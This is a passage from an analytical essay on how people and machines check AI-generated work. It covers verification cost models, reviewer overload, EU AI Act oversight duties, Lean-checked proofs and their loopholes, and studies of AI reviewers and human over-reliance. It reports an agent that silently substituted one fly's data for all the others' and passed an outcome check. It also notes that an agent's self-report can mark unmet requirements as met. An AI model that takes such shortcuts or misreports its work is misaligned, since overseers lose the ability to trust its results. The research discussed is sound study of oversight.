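The formula for the cost to verify counts an hour of waiting as costing the same as an hour of an expert's work, which is why an eight-week delay came to $6,400. But the accountant can do other work while waiting to see whether the cleaning company calls, and waiting to find out whether a hundred results were right is no harder than waiting to find out about one.

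Catalini and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that the expert is answerable for the result until it is known to be right or wrong, so the firm pays for responsibility rather than time spent inspecting. But the price of responsibility should depend on what could go wrong, and the formula gives $6,400 whether the invoice is for $4,200 or $4 million.

It may also be possible to check without waiting, for example by comparing the January list with the suppliers' statements. This could count as a shorter feedback delay, which is how Catalini and colleagues treat monitoring tools. The cost to verify then depends on which checks somebody has thought of as well as on the kind of task.

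So the formula probably overstates the cost of checking work whose results take a while to arrive. It may understate the cost of checking a long contract, where the checker has nothing to wait for but has to read all of it. It also has no term for the number of results waiting to be checked. The hundred agents appear in the argument, and the model limits human time in general, but in the formula a supplier list costs the same to verify whether agents produce one a day or 800, unless a shortage of experts drives up their wages.

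The model isn't fitted to data either. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the gap for any real industry, and the curves in their charts are illustrations. They point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the model, but those may also just have been the things that early systems did well.

They predict that the gap will widen because they assume computing power will grow while human experience won't. They expect experience to shrink because automation takes away the work juniors learn from, and experts' corrections become training data for their replacements. The result also depends partly on how they define verification. Once a machine can do a check, such as a software test, they count it as execution, not verification. Human verification then includes only what is still hard to automate, so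 its continued scarcity is not very surprising.

### Whether tools make checking cheaper

Much depends on whether tools can lower the cost to verify, and Catalini and colleagues' account allows for substantial reductions. They prove that any tool that shortens the feedback delay, or lets an expert check more in an hour, lowers this cost for every task that has one. This never reduces the verifiable share or widens the gap. Their examples are audited records of what agents did, registers of past incidents, and software that condenses an agent's behaviour into a few signals an expert can read. If such tools brought two of the wholesaler's four unaffordable checks within budget, its exposure would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 without slowing automation.

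Some work is already much easier to check than to understand. Catalini and colleagues cite mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can verify an answer without knowing how the machine found it.

Catalini and colleagues are more sceptical about using AI to do the checking. The cost would fall with the price of computing, but they argue that a checker built like the AI that did the work will tend to miss the same errors. Firms would then record more verified work even as that work matched what people wanted less closely. The argument is plausible, but they assume the effect is large rather than measuring it.

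They describe the gap as "structurally destined to widen" but also write that the bad outcome is "not inevitable". Both statements can be true only if the first means that the gap will widen unless people invest enough in checking. AI could lower both costs, and the model can't show which will fall faster.

### When approval continues and examination stops

Reviewers who can't keep up can let a queue build, or they can go on approving things and examine each one less. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, wrote down the condition for avoiding both, and it includes the volume of work that is missing from the cost formula:

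V × L ≤ C

The reviewer time needed in a period is the number of results that arrive multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If this stays above the time reviewers have, they must skip some results or review all of them less thoroughly. Naito calls such oversight nominal, because people still sign off on work they haven't properly examined.

An institution may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. Suppose 1,000 results arrive each month, 50 of them are wrong, and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. Then output doubles, but the number of reviewers stays the same. They have half as long for each result and now catch only 40% of the errors, so they still catch 40 but miss 60. Anyone who judges the review by the number of errors caught will see no change, although six times as many are getting through.

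The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices. When a promotion cut the hours that trained examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The cut came from a promotion rule rather than a rise in applications, but either would leave reviewers short of time.

There are also signs that the amount of work to check is growing quickly. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. At two computer science conferences in 2025, about one accepted paper in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Many reviewers evidently weren't looking up references, which is about the easiest check they can make.

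Naito also worked out how long extra reviewers would help. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone the overload by only 2.6 years. Even permanently cutting the load by 95% would postpone it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the time left. Naito therefore proposes capping how much material enters review, based on features anyone can count, such as pages and claims.

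These figures depend on the assumption that the load grows at a steady compound rate. Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and also shows that overload never occurs if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load. The outcome again depends on whether tools can speed up reviewers year after year.

The argument is also meant to cover institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A wholesale firm, by contrast, can switch off some of its agents, so if its accountant has 800 lists to check, somebody at the firm decided to produce them, perhaps for the reasons Catalini and colleagues give.

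Reviewers can stop examining work even when they have time, because they have nothing useful to examine. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes agents that give users pause buttons and approval prompts but little help in finding out what they are approving. Adding a prompt is easier for a developer than building a usable account of what the agent did. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart, and the log came to 7,230 words. A user would need the log to check the agents' process, but could check their answer by looking up the birthplaces on a map.

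In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly's data in place of all the others'. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

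The check failed because it compared a single answer with a known value, and the answer was right by luck. Running the same analysis on several other groups of flies would still have been an outcome check, and it would probably have exposed the shortcut. In ordinary research, though, nobody has a known answer to compare with. Passi and Singh studied a team that was testing agents, so their cases show how a review can miss an error but not how often this happens.

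They also warn that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", a term for those who take the blame for system failures they had no means to prevent. An organisation may find such a person useful even if they catch nothing, because the approval always has someone's name on it. This may be one reason nominal review lasts.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as Naito summarises it, the overseers must be able to monitor these systems and to detect and deal with anomalies. This duty falls largely on the provider, the company that develops the system, which has to make such oversight possible.

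Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

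Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

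These rules won't cover most automated work, even after they take effect. A script that reconciles ledgers is very unlikely to count as high-risk, and so is most of the code that agents write.

Where the duties apply, Article 26 is clearer about who should check results than about how thoroughly they should check them. Its requirements for competence and authority usefully rule out a reviewer who can't recognise a bad result or has no power to reject one. But it sets no minimum time for each result and no limit on how many results one person may oversee. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A company could appoint a well-qualified person to review 50 job applications a day, raise the number to 5,000, and still cite that person's training as evidence of competence.

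A regulator could object that "necessary support" includes enough time, and that nobody can detect anomalies in 5,000 applications a day. That seems the better reading, but companies may not plan for it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

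The law's effect will therefore depend on what inspectors ask for. In Catalini and colleagues' model, penalties make a firm spend more on checking because they make its failures more expensive. A penalty for having no qualified overseer gives the firm a reason to appoint one, but not to give that person more time. To find out whether the check still works, an inspector would have to put known defects into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer sends back.

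## The case that machines will take over the judging

An inspector could test an AI reviewer as easily as a human one, by planting known defects in the work it checks. People who expect machines to take over the judging believe that AI reviewers will do better than domain experts on such tests, finding more defects per hour at a lower price. A human check would then add cost, and it might also add mistakes, because a person who makes the final decision can overrule a machine that was right.

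Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 results, 50 of which are wrong. It flags 45 of the wrong results and 30 sound ones. An expert then checks the 75 flagged results and clears 27 of the sound ones, but also clears 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Defects that escape | Sound results sent back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reviewer alone** | 5 | 30 |
| **AI reviewer, then expert** | 14 | 3 |

If an escaped defect costs $2,000 and sending back a sound result costs $100, the expert's decisions lose the firm $15,300, on top of the expert's pay. If sending back a sound result costs $1,000 instead, the same decisions gain the firm $9,000. Whether an AI reviewer makes the expert redundant therefore depends on its false alarms and how well the expert can recognise them, as well as on whether it finds more defects.

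### Computer-checked proof

Machine judging has gone furthest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents can write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the *kernel*, can check every step. This is a complete process check. People still have to do an outcome check, making sure that the statement and its definitions match what somebody wanted to prove.

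The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading people can avoid when a machine does the checking. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean version of the proof in 11 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it.

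According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and AI agents wrote everything else and reviewed each other's work. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If both had missed the error, agents might have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean should have rejected any proof of it.

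The platform they used checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems its proof relied on were true. An independent recheck therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and searched for circular dependencies, which would have let a theorem support its own proof. A comparator program also confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics.

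Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year, £1 million grant to lead a project formalising the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the agents' code himself and looked for cheating. He had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it found. That is very little reading for a proof of this size, but knowing where a cheat could hide required expertise.

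Buzzard already thought Wiles's proof 99.9% likely to be right, so the exercise was more a test of the method than of the proof. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, was a harder test of the published record. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalized the classification in Lean in 24 days. They found many minor slips and 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

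The most substantial error was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true despite the error, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) takes a different route to it. The error had got past specialists, which is good evidence that machines will take over the judging.

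Some mathematicians already wait for a machine to check their results before releasing them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean can mark an invalid proof as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted. The security company had found a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. When the part was set to start at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

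The trick worked only because Lean lets a proof rely on compiled code, not because of a flaw in the kernel. Relying on compiled code adds an extra axiom to the list that Lean prints on request, so anyone who read the list would have seen it. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. The kernel has also had at least one bug, which is a reason to run a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic did.

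Definitions can also be wrong. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Jireh Loreaux posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that redefined powers so that every power equals 1. The theorem then means only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Loreaux imagined the redefinition buried in 500 files, where a reader who looked only at the theorem would miss it.

The most common problem may be that a proof is sound but proves something other than the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains what such code does and doesn't establish. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard wrote that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove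 Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and a checker has to know enough algebra to notice the difference.

A comparator can automatically check that a formal proof proves the intended theorem if somebody else has already written down the statement. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes an AI-written proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification of finite simple groups, that passed a check against a version posed independently by a public benchmark. A new theorem has no such version, and one team that formalised a result said in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that its members had checked the critical statements by hand.

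A formal proof could have shown that the script used by the accountant with the two ledgers followed its duplicate rule exactly, but this would not have helped, because the rule itself was wrong.

People may also want a proof to be more than correct. Mathlib's maintainers want code that others can read and build on, and The Next Web reports that they do not currently accept AI reviews. In September, about 3,000 proposed changes to the library were open, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The kernel can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether later theorems should use that definition.

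### Filtering before an expert reads

Formalising research still takes a lot of effort, and most work outside mathematics has no formal statement to prove. Even so, an AI reviewer can save experts time by discarding some bad results before the experts read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for problems where AI produces many candidate solutions but few valid ones. Rejecting a valid solution may lose a discovery, whereas an invalid one that gets through wastes some of an expert's time. *One-sided verification* therefore limits the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, such as to 5%, and tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

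The number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − m))

where p is the share of all candidates that are valid, r is the share of invalid candidates the filter rejects, and m is the share of valid candidates it rejects by mistake. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are valid and there is no filter, the expert reads 50 for each valid one. A filter that rejects 58% of the invalid ones and loses 5% of the valid ones brings this down to about 23.

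Simply asking a model whether a whole solution is right doesn't work well. Nie and colleagues started from the idea that it is easier to check a particular alleged error than to find one, and built a system called OSVerify that separates the two jobs:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and usually splits each part again.
2. For the whole solution and for every part, the model lists possible errors, with the full solution in view.
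3. A second step, the validator, looks at one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The validator repeats each decision 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any alleged error received.
5. The filter rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, which depends on how many valid solutions the user is willing to lose.

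The researchers tested the idea on research-level problems, and the results supported it. They measured how well a model's scores separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model reached 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged particular errors.

They then compared OSVerify with two simpler methods, a single judgement by the model and a vote among 16 judgements. They chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate the situation where problems are beyond a model's reliable ability. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition-level problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

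| Invalid solutions rejected, losing at most 5% of valid ones | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single judgement** | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| **Vote of 16** | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| **OSVerify** | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| **OSVerify with a specially trained validator** | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Given the research-level figures and 20 valid solutions in 1,000, an expert would read about 34 solutions for each valid one after the vote, 23 after OSVerify and 20 with the trained validator, compared with 50 without any filtering. That is a large reduction, but the expert would still have to read many invalid proofs.

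Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they reported results on. A user who had to fix a threshold in advance might lose more valid solutions than planned. This loss would be hard to notice, since nobody reads what the filter rejects. Checking a sample of the rejected solutions could reveal it, but the sample would have to be large because so few of them would be valid.

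The researchers also tried OSVerify with stronger models on real mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. The researchers also paired OSVerify with an AI problem solver that produced proofs of three open statements connected with the Langlands programme, a far-reaching set of conjectures in number theory and geometry. OSVerify passed the proofs, and experts then confirmed they were correct. These are selected successes, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that the method can be useful on work that only specialists can judge. Nie and colleagues still consider expert review essential for establishing that a result is valid.

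### AI review of papers

Reviews of a whole scientific paper are harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the paper's errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, therefore planted 10 errors in each of 10 psychology papers. Some were altered passages and others were deletions, such as the removal of the sentence that explained how the study calculated its main measure. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so the final set contains subtler ones.

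The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents per error caught. Another commercial tool, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper and caught only 57, though it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did.

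No system found the remaining seven errors, all of which were omissions. One paper had lost its statement that the researchers had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because researchers who measure many things and report only the ones that worked can present a chance result as a discovery. Since nothing on the page is wrong, the reviewer has to know what should be there to notice the omission, just as the accountant has to know that the list should include a cleaning company.

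False alarms could be a serious problem, but Litvak didn't measure them. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws too. Somebody would still have to go through them, and the time that takes could raise the cost far above four cents per error.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms. The researchers built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, with a second pass to remove doubtful findings. They ran it on 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. They checked 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

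To estimate *recall*, the share of mistakes that the checker finds, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The checker caught 60% of them, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics and formulas. A clean report would therefore be weak evidence that a paper has no mistakes.

All 2,500 papers had already passed human peer review. If the 83% precision held for the whole collection, reviewers had let through almost four real mistakes per paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers, because most of the mistakes were minor and reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is new and important, which the checker did not assess. Precision may also be different in other papers, because the 316 alleged mistakes came from papers with at least one potentially serious flag. But a journal would find it hard to justify relying on human readers alone to catch routine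 errors in formulas and tables.

### People and AI reviewers together

Neither benchmark gave the planted errors to human reviewers, so neither can show that the machines are better than people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, more directly compared models the company had trained to criticise code with contractors it paid to review code. The models caught more bugs than the contractors. Contractors working with a model caught about as many as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

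The 2025 audit suggests a similar division of labour. The people who reviewed the checker's findings rejected 53 as false alarms, about one in six. Their severity ratings also differed from the checker's. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the people rated 86 as potentially serious and the checker 76, but only 62 were on both lists. An editor who read only the mistakes on the checker's list would have missed 24 that people rated as potentially serious. The study can't settle which ratings of those 24 were right, and severity depends partly on what the reader wants from the paper.

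Adding a person doesn't always help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better and to hurt when the machine was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and cover many tasks besides checking, but they support the worry that experts will overrule machines that are right. A firm may do better to let people decide only the questions on which they are known to be better than the machine.

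Adding more reviewers doesn't guarantee that they'll catch a mistake either. In 2026 OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers had missed it, and so had 12 rounds of AI review with two of the strongest models available. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the way a reviewer searches matters as well as the number of reviews.

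Anthropic checked a new result in number theory in several ways. Some agents looked for counterexamples and tried to prove the result again from scratch, and Claude worked with a staff member on a Lean version. Two of the company's mathematicians studied what the result meant and how it related to earlier work, which were questions the Lean check could not answer.

### Shared blind spots

Catalini and colleagues objected that an AI reviewer built like the AI that did the work will tend to miss the same errors. Litvak's results give this some support. Rerunning the same model three times found no additional errors, whereas pooling different models found many more. But even different models missed many of the same errors. If the best systems from each of the five companies in the benchmark had missed errors independently, about 2 of the 100 errors would have been missed by all five. The full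 set of systems together missed 7, even though it had more chances to find them.

Such overlap can arise without similar training. Some errors are hard to spot, and human reviewers might have missed the same seven. People share blind spots too, especially if they learned the subject from the same books. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, reports that Axiom's formal verification system flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann stated in a 1976 theorem but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called colleagues, who told him that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it did. They may well have been right that the gap was harmless, but the assumption had gone unproved for half a century.

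A check is most useful when it can fail for different reasons than the work did. Lean's kernel meets this condition because it applies fixed rules, regardless of whether a step looks plausible. The agents that wrote the Fermat proof shared a model, yet one caught another's false lemma by computing a case instead of arguing about it. For the ledgers, a second model might accept the duplicate rule as the first did, but the suppliers' statements don't depend on the script. A firm can often get an independent check without a person, which weakens the objection as a defence of human checking.

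### Who says what was wanted, and who answers for it

A machine needs some description of what the owner wanted before it can judge whether a result matches. Supporters of machine judging can reply that people often need to describe this only once. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and FrontierCode's maintainers wrote down their criteria before any model attempted the tasks. An AI reviewer can also ask questions, or infer a firm's wishes from its records.

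With new work, though, people often find out what they wanted only when they see a result that lacks it. The 38 theorems with mismatched code show that the problem exists even in mathematics, where stating the goal exactly is part of the discipline. Reading a statement still takes far less work than reading its proof, so experts could remain necessary but spend much less time on each result.

A client who loses money because of a bad memo wants someone to put it right, and an AI reviewer can't pay damages or lose a licence. A firm can accept liability for results that none of its staff have read, just as a manufacturer answers for parts that nobody inspected one by one. Being liable gives the firm a reason to find out how good its checks are, but unless the law requires human oversight, having a person read every result is only one way to check.

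Whoever accepts the liability needs to know how often the AI reviewer is wrong. Planted errors can show how much it misses. To measure its false alarms, as Litvak points out, experts have to go through its comments and decide which are correct. They could do this for a sample, but they would have to repeat it, because several of the models Litvak tested keep the same name when their providers update them. A firm could otherwise rely on a reviewer that its experts had never tested.

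## Can experts catch errors that look right?

Experts can test an AI reviewer only if they can tell which of its comments are right, so even AI review depends at some point on people who can recognise defects. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike have argued that judging work is generally easier than doing it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has replied that this fails when the judge doesn't know which properties to look for.

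### Is judging easier than doing?

Checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it in some cases. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this idea, P ≠ NP, which implies that for many problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way to find one.

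Leike, then at OpenAI, claimed in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the principle holds far outside mathematics. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also used figures from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they missed the same mistake.

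Christiano makes a similar claim about research and engineering in general, from computer chips to scientific theories, especially when the judge can run experiments.

Leike also listed exceptions. For example, it's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Two of his exceptions matter more for automated work. Somebody may have built the work to deceive its judge, or the judge may be unable to try it out. Nobody should run a program that might be malicious just to test it, and Leike thought that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

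Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues from household goods such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to prevent these flaws, because buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward them for it. He expects work that people delegate to AI to disappoint them for the same reason.

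Readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that people who look closely at popular products mostly find clever features, and that a buyer only needs something that makes life better, not the best possible design. Another thought that hard-to-check work is dangerous only when the reviewer feels sure of it, because a good reviewer sends back work that is too hard to follow.

A third comment supports Wentworth. People who do a job themselves can stick to methods they understand, but a checker has to deal with whatever method somebody else used. An accountant who reconciled the two ledgers by hand would have no reason to discard invoices by date and amount, so would never have to ask what happens when two suppliers bill the same sum.

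The two sides are partly answering different questions, because checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too hard to do reliably. If checking a supplier list takes a tenth as long as compiling it but misses half the errors, Leike and Christiano are right that checking is easier, but the firm still pays the wrong people. Wentworth judges his refrigerator as a consumer, whereas a refrigeration engineer would know what to look for. His argument therefore applies more to untrained judges than to domain experts, unless automated work goes wrong in ways that experts haven't learned to expect from years of checking people's work.

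### Where a subtle error shows

*LLM verification* (2025) classes "whether code passes a specific test" as cheap to check and "whether code fulfills a specification" as costly. The accountant made a cheap check, comparing the totals, and took it as the answer to the costly question of whether every balance was right. A matching total can hide at least three kinds of subtle error:

| Where the error shows | Example | What would expose it |
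|---|---|---|
| **In the result** | The cleaning company is missing from the list | Comparing the list with suppliers' statements |
| **Only in the process** | The duplicate rule is wrong, but no two suppliers billed the same sum this month, so the list is right | Reading the script, or running it on other months |
| **Only later or elsewhere** | The list includes an invoice for pallets that arrived broken, which only the warehouse knows | Asking the warehouse, or waiting for the supplier's credit note |

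An accountant who knows the firm's suppliers might notice, without looking at any statements, that the cleaning company is missing. Field knowledge helps most with errors like this, because the expert has the evidence in front of them and only has to recognise it.

A script that happens to produce a correct list from a wrong rule is defective if the firm plans to reuse it. Checking the results can expose such an error only if somebody repeats the work on different data, as with the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe.

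Nobody can find the broken pallets by studying the list or the script, however carefully. The harm from finding out late also varies. Feng and Liu (2026) point out in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that a buggy prototype wastes an afternoon, while a false research claim can mislead a whole field. Even waiting for the result doesn't always show whether a piece of work was correct. Wentworth describes a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. When it fails, the worker who built one connector may never learn whether that connector was sound.

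### People checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. They weren't experts in the tasks, although tasks such as finding the price of aquarium tickets require little expertise.

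In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could follow its work through a log, screenshots and a live view of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

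Participants sometimes had the evidence and didn't use it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a restaurant order, although the order on the screen had only two.

Participants also didn't always know what to look for, which was Wentworth's worry. Tickets cost less for residents of Washington State, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The price also varied by day, and the three participants who realised this wanted to handle it in different ways. But some errors didn't matter to the person who wanted the work. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough, so the missing recipe wasn't a defect.

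The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed what a right answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half with the others.

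People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This was a process check, but it covered only the plan. The accountant's script also followed a reasonable plan, comparing two ledgers, but went wrong in carrying it out. The flowchart emphasized the plan most, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

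For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the agent's full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display (73%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77%).

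That small gain came from people accepting two more sound answers than with the old display, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. With only 11 such answers per display, the size of the increase is very uncertain.

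This is *over-reliance*, or accepting automated work more readily than its error rate justifies. Participants accepted 33 of 48 answers with the old display and 35 with the new one, though only 24 were right in each case. They could not have known that the researchers had made half the answers wrong, so the study can't show how much people over-rely on an agent they use every day.

The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted according to the agent's own account, a weakness that would be hard to avoid in a real product. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Such a display makes the agent's account easier to read but can't correct it.

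### Consultants and a convincing wrong answer

Real experts might have done better. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 Boston Consulting Group management consultants on tasks that resembled their daily work. The experiment took place in 2023, so the model was GPT-4. The working paper came out that September and the journal article in March 2026, according to Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

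About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, which GPT-4 could help with. Those who used it finished 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. The other 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Based on pretests, the researchers expected GPT-4 to reach the wrong conclusion even with all the material.

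| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a briefing on how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendation** | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| **Average time** | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| **Coherence, out of 10** | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants in the two GPT-4 groups combined were right 19 percentage points less often than those who worked without it. One of the two groups was briefed on how to write better prompts, which seems to have made its results worse, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

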